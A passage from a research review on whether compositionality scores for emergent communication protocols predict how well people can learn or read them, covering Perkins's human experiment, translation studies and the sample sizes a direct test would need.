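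People learned much smaller codes, with two attributes, and the scores look different at that size. Take five colours and five shapes, ignore chance resemblances between words, and let three colours come before the shape and two after it. There are 300 pairs of objects, and 100 of them share a colour or a shape. Under SHUFDET, 70 of those 100 pairs also share a word in the same place. The other 30 share a shape word that has moved, so edit distance treats their messages as unrelated. Topsim is then

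(70 × 200) / √(100 × 200 × 70 × 230) = 0.78.

The same method gives the other figures below. PROJ is missing because its scores depend on the random weights.

| Code, with 25 objects | Topsim | Posdis |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 1 | 1 |
| PERM | 1 | 1 |
| SHUFDET | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| ROT | 0.63 | 0.50 |

A topsim of 0.78 is hardly low on this scale, so SHUFDET's bad score comes partly from the size of the codes that Perkins scored. Five attributes allow 120 word orders, compared with only two for two attributes. SHUFDET's posdis is still very low, well below ROT's.

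### Typing secret codes

Perkins recruited paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a game called "Secret Spy Codes". The screen showed a coloured shape, and the worker typed its code. Each game had 50 questions and used a single code.

The experiment used two vocabularies. One had three-letter English abbreviations for five colours and five shapes. The other had invented two-letter words built from a four-letter alphabet, so a red circle might be *adba*. Workers found the invented words hard to remember, so Perkins used only three colours and three shapes with them.

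Workers started with two colour–shape combinations and got another after every eight questions, though they could add or remove combinations themselves. A correct answer earned more points when more combinations were in use. Pay depended partly on points because, when Perkins paid a flat rate, workers learned to type random answers and finish quickly. The results exclude anyone with fewer than 50 points, and typing the same answer throughout earned about 41.

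Workers could at any time open a training panel that showed the codes for all the combinations in play except three that Perkins held out. Accuracy on those three matters most because workers couldn't look them up. The margins in the table come from Perkins.

| Code | Workers, English | Held-out accuracy, English | Workers, invented | Held-out accuracy, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 15 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 18 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |
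| SHUFDET | 17 | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 17 | 0.06 ± 0.06 |
| PERM | 18 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 17 | 0.04 ± 0.05 |
| PROJ | 17 | 0.04 ± 0.08 | 15 | 0.02 ± 0.04 |
| ROT | 21 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 18 | 0.04 ± 0.07 |

With English abbreviations, the scores were wrong in both ways that matter to someone choosing a protocol for people. PERM scores as high as concatenation, but people got only a fifth of its held-out codes right. SHUFDET scores lower than PERM, but people did at least as well with it as with concatenation. The difference in accuracy between SHUFDET and PERM is 0.5, with a combined margin of about 0.28, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

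Posdis does especially badly here. It rates ROT above SHUFDET, and people got 2% of held-out codes right with ROT and 70% with SHUFDET.

The workers who had PERM made an effort, spending an average of 30 minutes on the game, about twice as long as those with plain concatenation, and earning at least as many points. They could apparently answer the ordinary questions by checking the panel, but most did not work out how to build a new code. This is a little surprising, because *ircdre* is an anagram of *redcir*, and one lucky guess would have revealed most of the pattern.

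### Why scattered letters might be hard

Futrell and Hahn, in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* (2025), offer a possible reason. People process language one sound or letter after another and predict what comes next, with limited memory for the prediction. Futrell and Hahn measure the load with predictive information, which is the mutual information between the past and the future of a stream of symbols:

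E = I(past; future) = Σ (*h*ₙ − *h*)

Here *h*ₙ is the uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who remembers the previous *n* − 1 symbols, *h* is the uncertainty that remains with unlimited memory, and the sum is over all *n* ≥ 1. E is low when remembering a few symbols is enough to predict the next one almost as well as with unlimited memory.

One simulation started with a code for 100 meanings, each expressed by two four-letter words, and applied every fixed rearrangement of the eight letters. Codes that kept each word's letters together had the lowest predictive information. Letters within a word help predict each other, and a reader has to remember them longer when letters from the other word come between them.

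In the small codes, someone reading *redcir* can finish with the colour before starting on the shape. Halfway through *ircdre*, both words are still unfinished, so the reader has to keep track of both at once. With five equally likely colours and five equally likely shapes, this can mean keeping track of up to 4.6 bits of information instead of 2.3.

No people learned a code in these simulations, and some codes that scattered the parts of words did better than some that kept them together. The workers could also look at a whole message for as long as they liked. But the theory does predict a difference between concatenation and PERM, and topsim with position-by-position distances cannot detect that difference.

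A second measure may solve the problem with SHUFDET. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), a study of languages shaped by people and language models, reports Conklin and Smith's measure of word-order freedom alongside topsim. A researcher could use that measure to see why a topsim score is low. It wouldn't help with PERM, whose order is fixed.

### Do networks find the same codes hard?

Perkins trained networks on the large versions, which had 100,000 objects and messages of 20 letters from a four-letter alphabet. The networks in the next table were senders, which had to write the messages, as the workers did. Each figure is the number of training steps the networks needed to get 80% of letters right, divided by the number for plain concatenation. Perkins stopped training when the ratio reached 20.

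| Network | PERM | SHUFDET | PROJ | ROT | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 7 | over 20 |
| LSTM, ten times wider | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.7 | over 20 |
| Transformer | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 | over 20 |
| Fully connected, one layer | 1.1 | 11 | 1.9 | 20 or more | 20 or more |
| Fully connected, two layers | 1.0 | 7 | 2.1 | 20 or more | 20 or more |

Networks and people differ most clearly on PERM. No network in the table needed noticeably more training for PERM than for concatenation, but people's accuracy on held-out codes fell from 0.6 with concatenation to 0.2 with PERM.

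Only the results for fully connected networks support Perkins's further claim that SHUFDET is a code people can use and networks cannot. Even those results are uncertain, since the main table gives the one-layer network a ratio above 20 and the appendix gives 11 ± 6. An LSTM needed 60% more training for SHUFDET than for concatenation, which is less than it needed for PROJ or ROT. The networks also had a harder version of the task than people, since they had to learn which of 120 word orders went with each of ten values.

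Perkins also trained LSTM receivers, which read the codes, for as long as they needed to reach 95% accuracy on concatenation. In the same time they reached 93% on PERM, 88% on SHUFDET and 83% on ROT, but only 53% on PROJ. ROT was therefore much easier than PROJ for an LSTM to read, although it was much harder to write. People only wrote codes in this experiment, so it doesn't show how well they would have read them.

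The one-layer fully connected network adds up points for letters in the same way as the version of TRE that did best on the nine codes of Korbak and colleagues. In the time the network took to get 99% of the letters right for concatenation, it got 85% right for PROJ, 74% for SHUFDET and 48% for ROT.

That version of TRE would therefore probably rate PROJ as fairly compositional. It also wouldn't penalize SHUFDET, at least with two attributes, just as it doesn't penalize REORDERED. Using it would correct the error on SHUFDET but introduce a new one on PROJ, which people could hardly use.

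### Perkins's explanation for the missing link

Perkins wanted to explain why Chaabouni and colleagues had found so little connection between compositionality scores and generalization. If networks can use rules such as ROT and PROJ, they might develop protocols that generalize well but get low compositionality scores and look disorderly to people.

The network experiments make this plausible but don't test it directly, because they measured how fast the networks learned the training objects. An LSTM that learns ROT faster than a holistic code is exploiting some of ROT's regularity, but it may still write the wrong message for a new object. Kharitonov and Baroni's LSTMs fully learned a code with similar arithmetic and still failed on most new inputs.

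*Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) instead emphasizes the similarity between people and networks, citing the finding of Galke and colleagues that structure helps both. The two results are compatible because the languages in that study were made by people and so probably included nothing like PERM, where people and networks differ most clearly.

Perkins tried to build a network with preferences closer to people's. One part produces letters, another moves on to the next word, and a learned signal marks the end of each word. The best version needed 1.27 times as much training for SHUFDET as for concatenation, while an ordinary LSTM needed 1.8 times as much in the same test. But the new network learned PERM as fast as concatenation, so it still had no preference for keeping a word's letters together.

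A larger network may be an even worse stand-in for a person. Perkins concludes that size makes little difference to these ratios, yet ROT's ratio fell from 7 to 2.7 when the LSTM became ten times wider. Language models show a similar pattern with whole sentences. *Scaling Makes It Possible* reports that rearranging the words by a fixed rule raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 58% for GPT-2 and 17% for Qwen2.5-14B, which is about a hundred times larger. But the smallest Qwen model's perplexity rose by only 22%, so size probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

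*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that such shuffles, which use a different order for each sentence length, are among the few unnatural languages that language models have difficulty learning. The models learn several others easily, which the paper takes as evidence that they model human learning poorly.

### Familiar words and unfamiliar ones

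SHUFDET's advantage disappeared with the invented vocabulary. Its accuracy was 0.06, about the same as for PERM, ROT and PROJ. This is surprising because each of the three colours is randomly assigned one of two orders, so a quarter of the time all three get the same order and the code is ordinary concatenation.

Even with concatenation, people's accuracy reached only 0.2. For that code, replacing English abbreviations with invented words lowered accuracy by 0.4, as much as scrambling the letters of the English abbreviations did. People who see *cirgrn* already know both words and only have to notice their order, whereas with *bacb* they first have to discover that it contains two words, split in the middle.

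Vocabulary may therefore matter more than structure, at least for people who spend 20 minutes on a code. The experiment can't establish this, because the two vocabularies also differed in word length and in the number of objects. With invented words, workers could see at most six combinations, so they had few examples from which to work out a rule.

Machine-invented messages usually resemble the invented vocabulary much more than the English one, so the high accuracy on SHUFDET is weak evidence that people could understand free word order in a trained protocol. The low accuracy on PERM is more worrying, since people failed even when they knew the words.

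Familiar vocabulary seems less important for large language models. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared codes that pairs of models had developed, the ones that looked less like English had higher success rates at first. A code that suits such models may therefore lack the familiar vocabulary that helped Perkins's workers most.

### How much five codes can prove

Perkins did not calculate a correlation between scores and human accuracy. It would have meant little, because with five codes a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level only if the two rankings are identical or exactly reversed. The experiment is more useful for its counterexamples. PERM shows that a code can have a perfect posdis score and still not be easy for people to learn. This holds for any number of attributes, because a fixed shuffle doesn't change posdis. The SHUFDET counterexample is weaker, since the gap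 in topsim is much smaller at the size people saw and the human advantage appeared with only one vocabulary.

Except on the held-out questions, workers in Perkins's game could look up answers in the open training panel or write them down, so they could score well without learning the code. Perkins found a negligible difference between codes on the questions that were not held out. Raviv and colleagues made people type labels from memory, so the two experiments measure different things.

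Many workers may also have seen too few examples. Someone who didn't change the schedule finished the English version with only seven of the 22 combinations in play, and so had seen each colour once or twice. Average totals ranged from 160 to 300 points out of a possible 1,050, so most people evidently kept the number of combinations small. Longer training might have raised accuracy on PERM, and perhaps on ROT for people who like puzzles.

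No one seems to have published a replication of the human task since 2021. Perkins also wrote all five codes by rule, rather than taking them from networks playing a signaling game, and each of the four altered codes contains one kind of disorder at full strength.

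## Whether people have been tested on machine-invented protocols

A search in December 2026 found no study that tested the scores directly by having people learn or read several network-invented protocols and comparing how well they did with the scores. Raviv and colleagues taught people languages that other people had made, and Perkins taught people codes that followed rules Perkins had designed.

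One query on the preprint server arXiv about whether people have been tested on machine-invented protocols returned nine papers, and none of the passages shown in the results described such a test. Four more queries were for particular works. The search did not cover the wider web, the medical database PubMed or the news, so it could have missed a study.

The survey by Bailey and colleagues, which covers about ten years of research, supports the same conclusion. Its catalogue of measures includes inspection by researchers but no test of human learners. In 2024, Jakubauskaitė, Alhama and Le went further in *Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, writing that the scores had not been "empirically evaluated" at all. That claim overlooks Korbak and colleagues, who had tested seven measures on nine codes four years earlier.

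Jakubauskaitė and colleagues propose a remedy similar to that earlier test. They are building grammars that range from barely to highly compositional, some with words that have several meanings. These grammars can show whether a score detects the structure that an experimenter put into a code, but the plan doesn't involve human readers.

### Researchers as readers

Chaabouni and colleagues wrote that compositional codes are easier for people to read, citing their own difficulty with tangled ones. This was in effect a reading test with one team of readers and two protocols, with posdis scores of 0.70 and 0.05. The readers already knew the scores. They also concentrated on positional order, which posdis measures and which they considered the easiest kind to describe.

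They calculated how much information each position carried and fed shuffled messages to the trained receiver, but did little ordinary reading. Someone who has to act on a message can't make that calculation or run that test.

Bailey and colleagues compare inspection to the work of a field linguist, who spends time with speakers of an unknown language and looks for patterns. In one example they reproduce, researchers found that symbol 5747 at the start of a message meant the picture contained an animal, and that a longer opening sequence stood for a particular type of bear.

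A field linguist can also test a guess by saying something new and seeing whether the speakers understand it. Researchers could do the same with a receiver network by writing a message for a new object and checking whether the network picks that object. This would take little effort and would at least show whether the researchers themselves could write in the protocol.

### People in the receiver's place

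*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) reports an early test in which people took over from a receiver network. The sender and receiver each saw two photographs, and the sender indicated one with a single symbol from a vocabulary of 100. The sender spent about half its training on a second task, naming objects with 100 English labels. Because the two tasks shared part of the network, many symbols came to match the labels.

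The sender learned to name objects from one collection of photographs while playing the game with pairs of pictures from another. For 298 of these pairs, people saw the two pictures and the English word that corresponded to the sender's symbol, and chose the picture that went better with the word. Each pair got ten answers, and 68% of all answers were right. Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 68% would be expected if people knew the answer for 36% of the pairs and guessed the rest.

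Most of the words didn't name anything prominent in the picture, but all ten people chose a stretch of sea for "dolphin", and eight of the ten chose a patch of land for "fence". The experiment therefore shows that people can often follow a network's loose use of English words, but nobody had to interpret the raw symbols, so it doesn't show that people can learn an unfamiliar code.

Lazaridou and colleagues did not compare the answers with a compositionality score. They had only one protocol, so there was nothing to correlate, and its messages were single symbols, which have no parts to combine.

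Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, came closer to the missing test by asking people to interpret agents' messages without labels. They compared two kinds of token (the unit an agent sends):

- A one-hot token is a row of zeros with a single 1. Every token is equally far from every other, so knowing what one means gives no clue to the rest.
- A prototype token is a point in a space, and the agents learn where to put it. In a game with nine landmarks, the tokens for neighbouring landmarks ended up close together.

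People recruited online used messages from five trained models to pick target images. They did better with prototypes than with one-hot tokens.

This is some evidence for the idea behind topsim. One-hot tokens are all equally far apart, so their topsim is undefined, as it is for the fully holistic code *aa*, *bb*, *xx*, *yy*. Prototypes place similar meanings near each other, and people were able to use that. But the tokens have no meaningful parts, so similarity helped people here, not composition. The study also compared two kinds of token, so it doesn't show whether people would find a protocol with a topsim of 0.4 easier than one with 0.3.

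### People on teams with agents

In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) had people work with agents that had developed their tokens by playing with each other. The researchers first analysed what the tokens encoded, removed messages that contained no information, and built an interface that let people use the rest.

In one experiment, a person and an agent played a search game called Parent and Lost Child, and the person had to work out what the tokens meant while using them. People learned prototype tokens faster and better than one-hot tokens. Karten and colleagues explain that people have to memorize one-hot tokens one by one, whereas the arrangement of the prototypes leaves less to learn.

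In a second experiment, a person and several agents had to cross a road junction without seeing each other. An intermediate rate of messages gave the lowest mental workload and the best team results. Among themselves, the agents did nearly as well with fewer messages. In the medium-sized version of the junction, they succeeded 96% of the time when they sent a message at every step and 93% when they sent one at about a quarter of the steps.

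Topsim, posdis, bosdis and TRE are calculated from pairs of meanings and messages, so they don't measure how often messages arrive. A protocol could be easy to read one message at a time and still overwhelm someone who gets a message every second. This study, too, compared kinds of token and rates of sending in its tests on people, rather than protocols with high and low scores.

### Languages that people and language models shape together

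*Shaping Shared Languages* had 45 people play a referential game. Thirty played in pairs, and the other 15 each played with a large language model. Everyone started with a holistic language that the experimenters had written, with words such as "watopo" and "sanasowi". The limited set of letters kept people from slipping into English. People first studied the words with their pictures and then used them to communicate.

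The study had human players and reports topsim for the resulting languages, but the players had helped shape those languages. A player can drop a word that is hard to remember or reuse a syllable that seems to fit, so the final language will suit that player whether or not it would suit anyone else. The original code also came from the experimenters, not a machine.

An earlier study, *Searching for Structure* (2024), used only language models. The models learned artificial languages, used them in a referential game and passed them on to new models, and the languages rapidly became easier for models to learn. The paper suggests including people in the game as a next step, which *Shaping Shared Languages* then did. Researchers could also teach the finished languages from the model-only games to new participants. Since the same research has already produced topsim scores, this may be the quickest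 way to run a direct test.

When researchers don't test people, they often use a new network as the learner. This substitution calls for caution. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) lists three findings about compositional structure that experiments on people have confirmed, and reports that experiments with networks had not yet reproduced two of them. The paper suggests this may be because networks lack human memory limits, or because they usually stay in one role, whereas people take turns as speaker and listener.

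### Translating messages into English

Another substitute for human readers is to translate the messages automatically and judge the translation. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, did this for agents that exchanged rows of 64 numbers instead of symbols. They treated an agent's message and an English phrase as equivalent if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about what the speaker had seen. For a message *z* and a phrase *z*′, the mismatch is

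q(*z*, *z*′) = E[D(β(*z*) ‖ β(*z*′))]

β(*z*) is the set of probabilities that a listener assigns to the possible situations after receiving *z*, D measures how far two such sets differ, and E is the average over the contexts in which the messages occur. The translation is the phrase with the smallest mismatch. If the average mismatch is at most *D*, a listener who acts rationally on the translation loses at most √(2*D*) of a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

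They could have chosen the phrases that produced the best results in the game, but they show by example how this could mislead people. Suppose the listener's language has only two words, "many" and "few", which describe how many sides a shape has, and the listener has to pull a lever according to the shape's size. If the shape is a large hexagon and the listener would pull the right lever only on hearing "few", a translator that optimizes only for success will call the hexagon "few". The listener then pulls the right lever because of a false description, so success in a task is not enough to show that a person has understood a message.

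Andreas and colleagues mostly used a "model human", a simple statistical model of how people interpret phrases. It agreed with real people 83% of the time about colours and 77% about both bird pictures and a driving game. In the driving game, the model human had to decide from a translated message which of two situations the agent had been in. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 77% for messages that people had written.

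If real people disagree with the model in 23% of cases, their accuracy on the translated messages could be anywhere from 34% to 80%. That range assumes that the model predicts people's responses to translated messages as well as it does for ordinary ones. The researchers did not compare any compositionality score with the results, and scores that count symbols would not apply to continuous messages anyway.

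For protocols made of symbols, *Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024) looks for the pairing of symbols with named concepts that best fits the messages. This gives both an overall score and a dictionary. In the small codes ORDERED and REORDERED, every letter fits its concept. The best dictionary for SCRAMBLED (*ax, by, ay, bx*) uses *a* for circle, *b* for square, *x* for red and *y* for blue. Six of the eight letters fit, but a reader who relied on this dictionary would get the colour of both squares wrong.

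A list of single letters also can't describe a code in which *a* means red in the first position and circle in the second. Still, researchers could give people the dictionary as a reading aid and count how many messages those people read correctly. This would show directly whether the matching score predicts how well people can read the messages.

### Translation without paired examples

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, translated whole messages and checked whether translation quality was related to compositionality scores. Their agents described photographs in six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and the receiver picked the right photograph out of ten. The four versions of the game differed in how similar the wrong photographs were to the right one.

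The translation system had already learned English when it received a collection of agents' messages and a collection of photo captions, with nothing to show which message matched which caption. It trained by translating a text into the other language and back until it recovered the original.

The researchers compared the translations with captions that people had written. On BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 100, the averages for the four games ranged from 6.1 to 9.2. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. The same system scored 5.7 on Chinese captions, though it had far fewer of those to learn from. On a separate measure of how well a text fits a photograph, the best of the four games scored 0.19, untrained agents 0.15 and human captions 0.29, so the best game closed less than a third of the gap between untrained agents and human captions.

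Levy and colleagues show how the scores were related to translation quality in a diagram, without printing the numbers:

- Adjusted mutual information, which measures how well messages match the categories of the photographs after allowing for chance, went with better results on both BLEU and METEOR. METEOR is a similar measure that also accepts synonyms.
- Topsim went with better results on METEOR.
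- Posdis and bosdis went with worse results on the standard measures of translation, but with translations that contained more new phrases.

If translation quality reflected how well people could read a protocol, this would be weak evidence against posdis and bosdis. The researchers translated only 12 protocols, three from each version of the game. Even if they pooled all 12, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level.

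The games were also a weak test of the scores, because between 93% and 99% of the messages about test photographs had already appeared in training. A translator could therefore do well by memorizing a caption for each whole message, without finding any meaningful parts. This may be why adjusted mutual information, which treats each message as a single unit, did best.

One of the published examples consists of symbol 44 followed by symbol 53 five times. The translation was "Two men are playing a video game together", which matched the caption exactly. Six symbols, five of them identical, can hardly describe all of that. The system probably learned which kind of photograph the message goes with and filled in the rest from its knowledge of captions. It sometimes added things that were not in the picture, such as a mouse.

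A person would have to find the same association without the system's advantages. Training a translator took about 48 hours for each model, and the system could go through the whole collection of messages repeatedly. It could also store arbitrary strings easily, so a scattered but fixed arrangement of letters, which was too hard for most of Perkins's workers, need not be a problem for a system of this kind. Good translations show that the messages contain the information, and they may be all that a person needs if the translator is always available, but they don't show that people could understand the messages without it.

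### How many protocols a direct test needs

In a test of whether topsim predicts how well people learn a protocol, the number of protocols matters most, because each protocol has only one topsim score. Testing a thousand people on the same protocol would show how hard that protocol was to learn, but not whether topsim correlates with how well people learn.

A standard formula gives the number of protocols *n* needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* at the 5% significance level:

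*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(*r*)]² + 3

where artanh(*r*) = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]. For *r* = 0.3, artanh(*r*) is 0.31, and *n* comes to about 85. For *r* = 0.5, it is about 29. Rank correlations need slightly more, about 90 and 31.

A test with ten protocols, the number of languages Raviv and colleagues used, would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.79 or more. With five, as in the study by Tucker and colleagues, the threshold is 0.96.

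If protocols' scores and how well people learn them both follow a bell curve, a correlation of *r* = 0.3 means that the higher-scoring of two protocols is also the one people learn better about 60% of the time. At *r* = 0.5, this rises to 67%. A score with a correlation much below 0.3 would hardly be worth using to choose a protocol for people.

The figures of 85 and 29 assume that the researcher measures exactly how hard each protocol is. In practice, some people learn better than others, and this noise weakens the correlation. If each protocol has *k* learners, and *v* is the share of the variation in individual results that comes from the protocol, the reliability of the average is

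*R* = *kv* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*v*]

and a true correlation of *r* shows up as *r*√*R*. The table assumes that *v* is 0.2 and that each person learns one protocol.

| Learners per protocol | Needed to detect a true correlation of 0.5 | Needed to detect a true correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 protocols, 420 people | 120 protocols, 1,200 people |
| 5 | 54 protocols, 270 people | 155 protocols, 775 people |
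| 1 | 155 protocols, 155 people | 434 protocols, 434 people |

Computers can produce many protocols, but human learners are expensive, so the cheapest design uses many protocols and very few learners for each. The smallest version needs 155 people, fewer than the 173 in Perkins's results. It would measure the overall correlation but not identify which high-scoring protocols people find opaque, because one learner isn't enough to tell whether a particular protocol is hard. A researcher could then test the most surprising protocols with ten or more learners each.

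### What the test would have to control

Vocabulary size, message length and the number of attributes can each create a false correlation between a protocol's score and how well people learn it. In Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments, topsim and bosdis fell as the number of possible messages grew, and people also find longer messages and larger vocabularies harder to memorize. More attributes give people more to learn and can also change how a score behaves.

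The safest solution is to keep all three the same for every protocol. The result would then apply only to that setting, so the researcher would need to repeat the test in at least one other. Adjusting for the three statistically takes only about three more protocols, but it fails if their effects are too complex for the adjustment to capture.

The size of the world is a harder problem. The networks of Chaabouni and colleagues generalized well only in large worlds, and people can't learn 10,000 messages in an hour. A researcher could train networks in a large world and teach people the messages for a small part of it, such as the 25 combinations of five colours and five shapes. The researcher should calculate the scores for that part as well as for the full protocol, because the part may be more or less orderly than the whole.

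Even when networks succeed, their protocols will allow more messages than they need. In the larger worlds that Chaabouni and colleagues tested, the smallest channel that worked allowed on average 5.9 times as many messages as there were inputs. People will therefore meet symbols that carry little or no information, and a good test should record whether they learn to ignore them.

The appearance of the symbols matters too. Networks produce numbered symbols, which the researcher must turn into something people can see or say. Randomly assigning syllables to symbols for each learner keeps a chance resemblance, such as *kiki* for a pointed shape, from consistently favouring one protocol. People should also answer from memory, unlike the workers in Perkins's game.

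Finally, the protocols should cover the range of scores that trained networks produce. Perfect codes and random strings would be useful only as a separate check that the task is neither too easy nor too hard.

A test of this size could also give an informative negative result. If 85 protocols showed no correlation and the measurements were accurate, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.21 to 0.21, which would rule out a correlation strong enough to be of much use. With 29 protocols, the interval would run from about −0.37 to 0.37, so a modest but useful correlation would still be possible.

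Finding out which score is best would be much harder. Suppose topsim correlates at 0.5 with people's success and posdis at 0.4, while the two scores correlate with each other at 0.67, as they did in Kaszyński's experiments. A study would need about 400 protocols to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, before allowing for noise in the human results.
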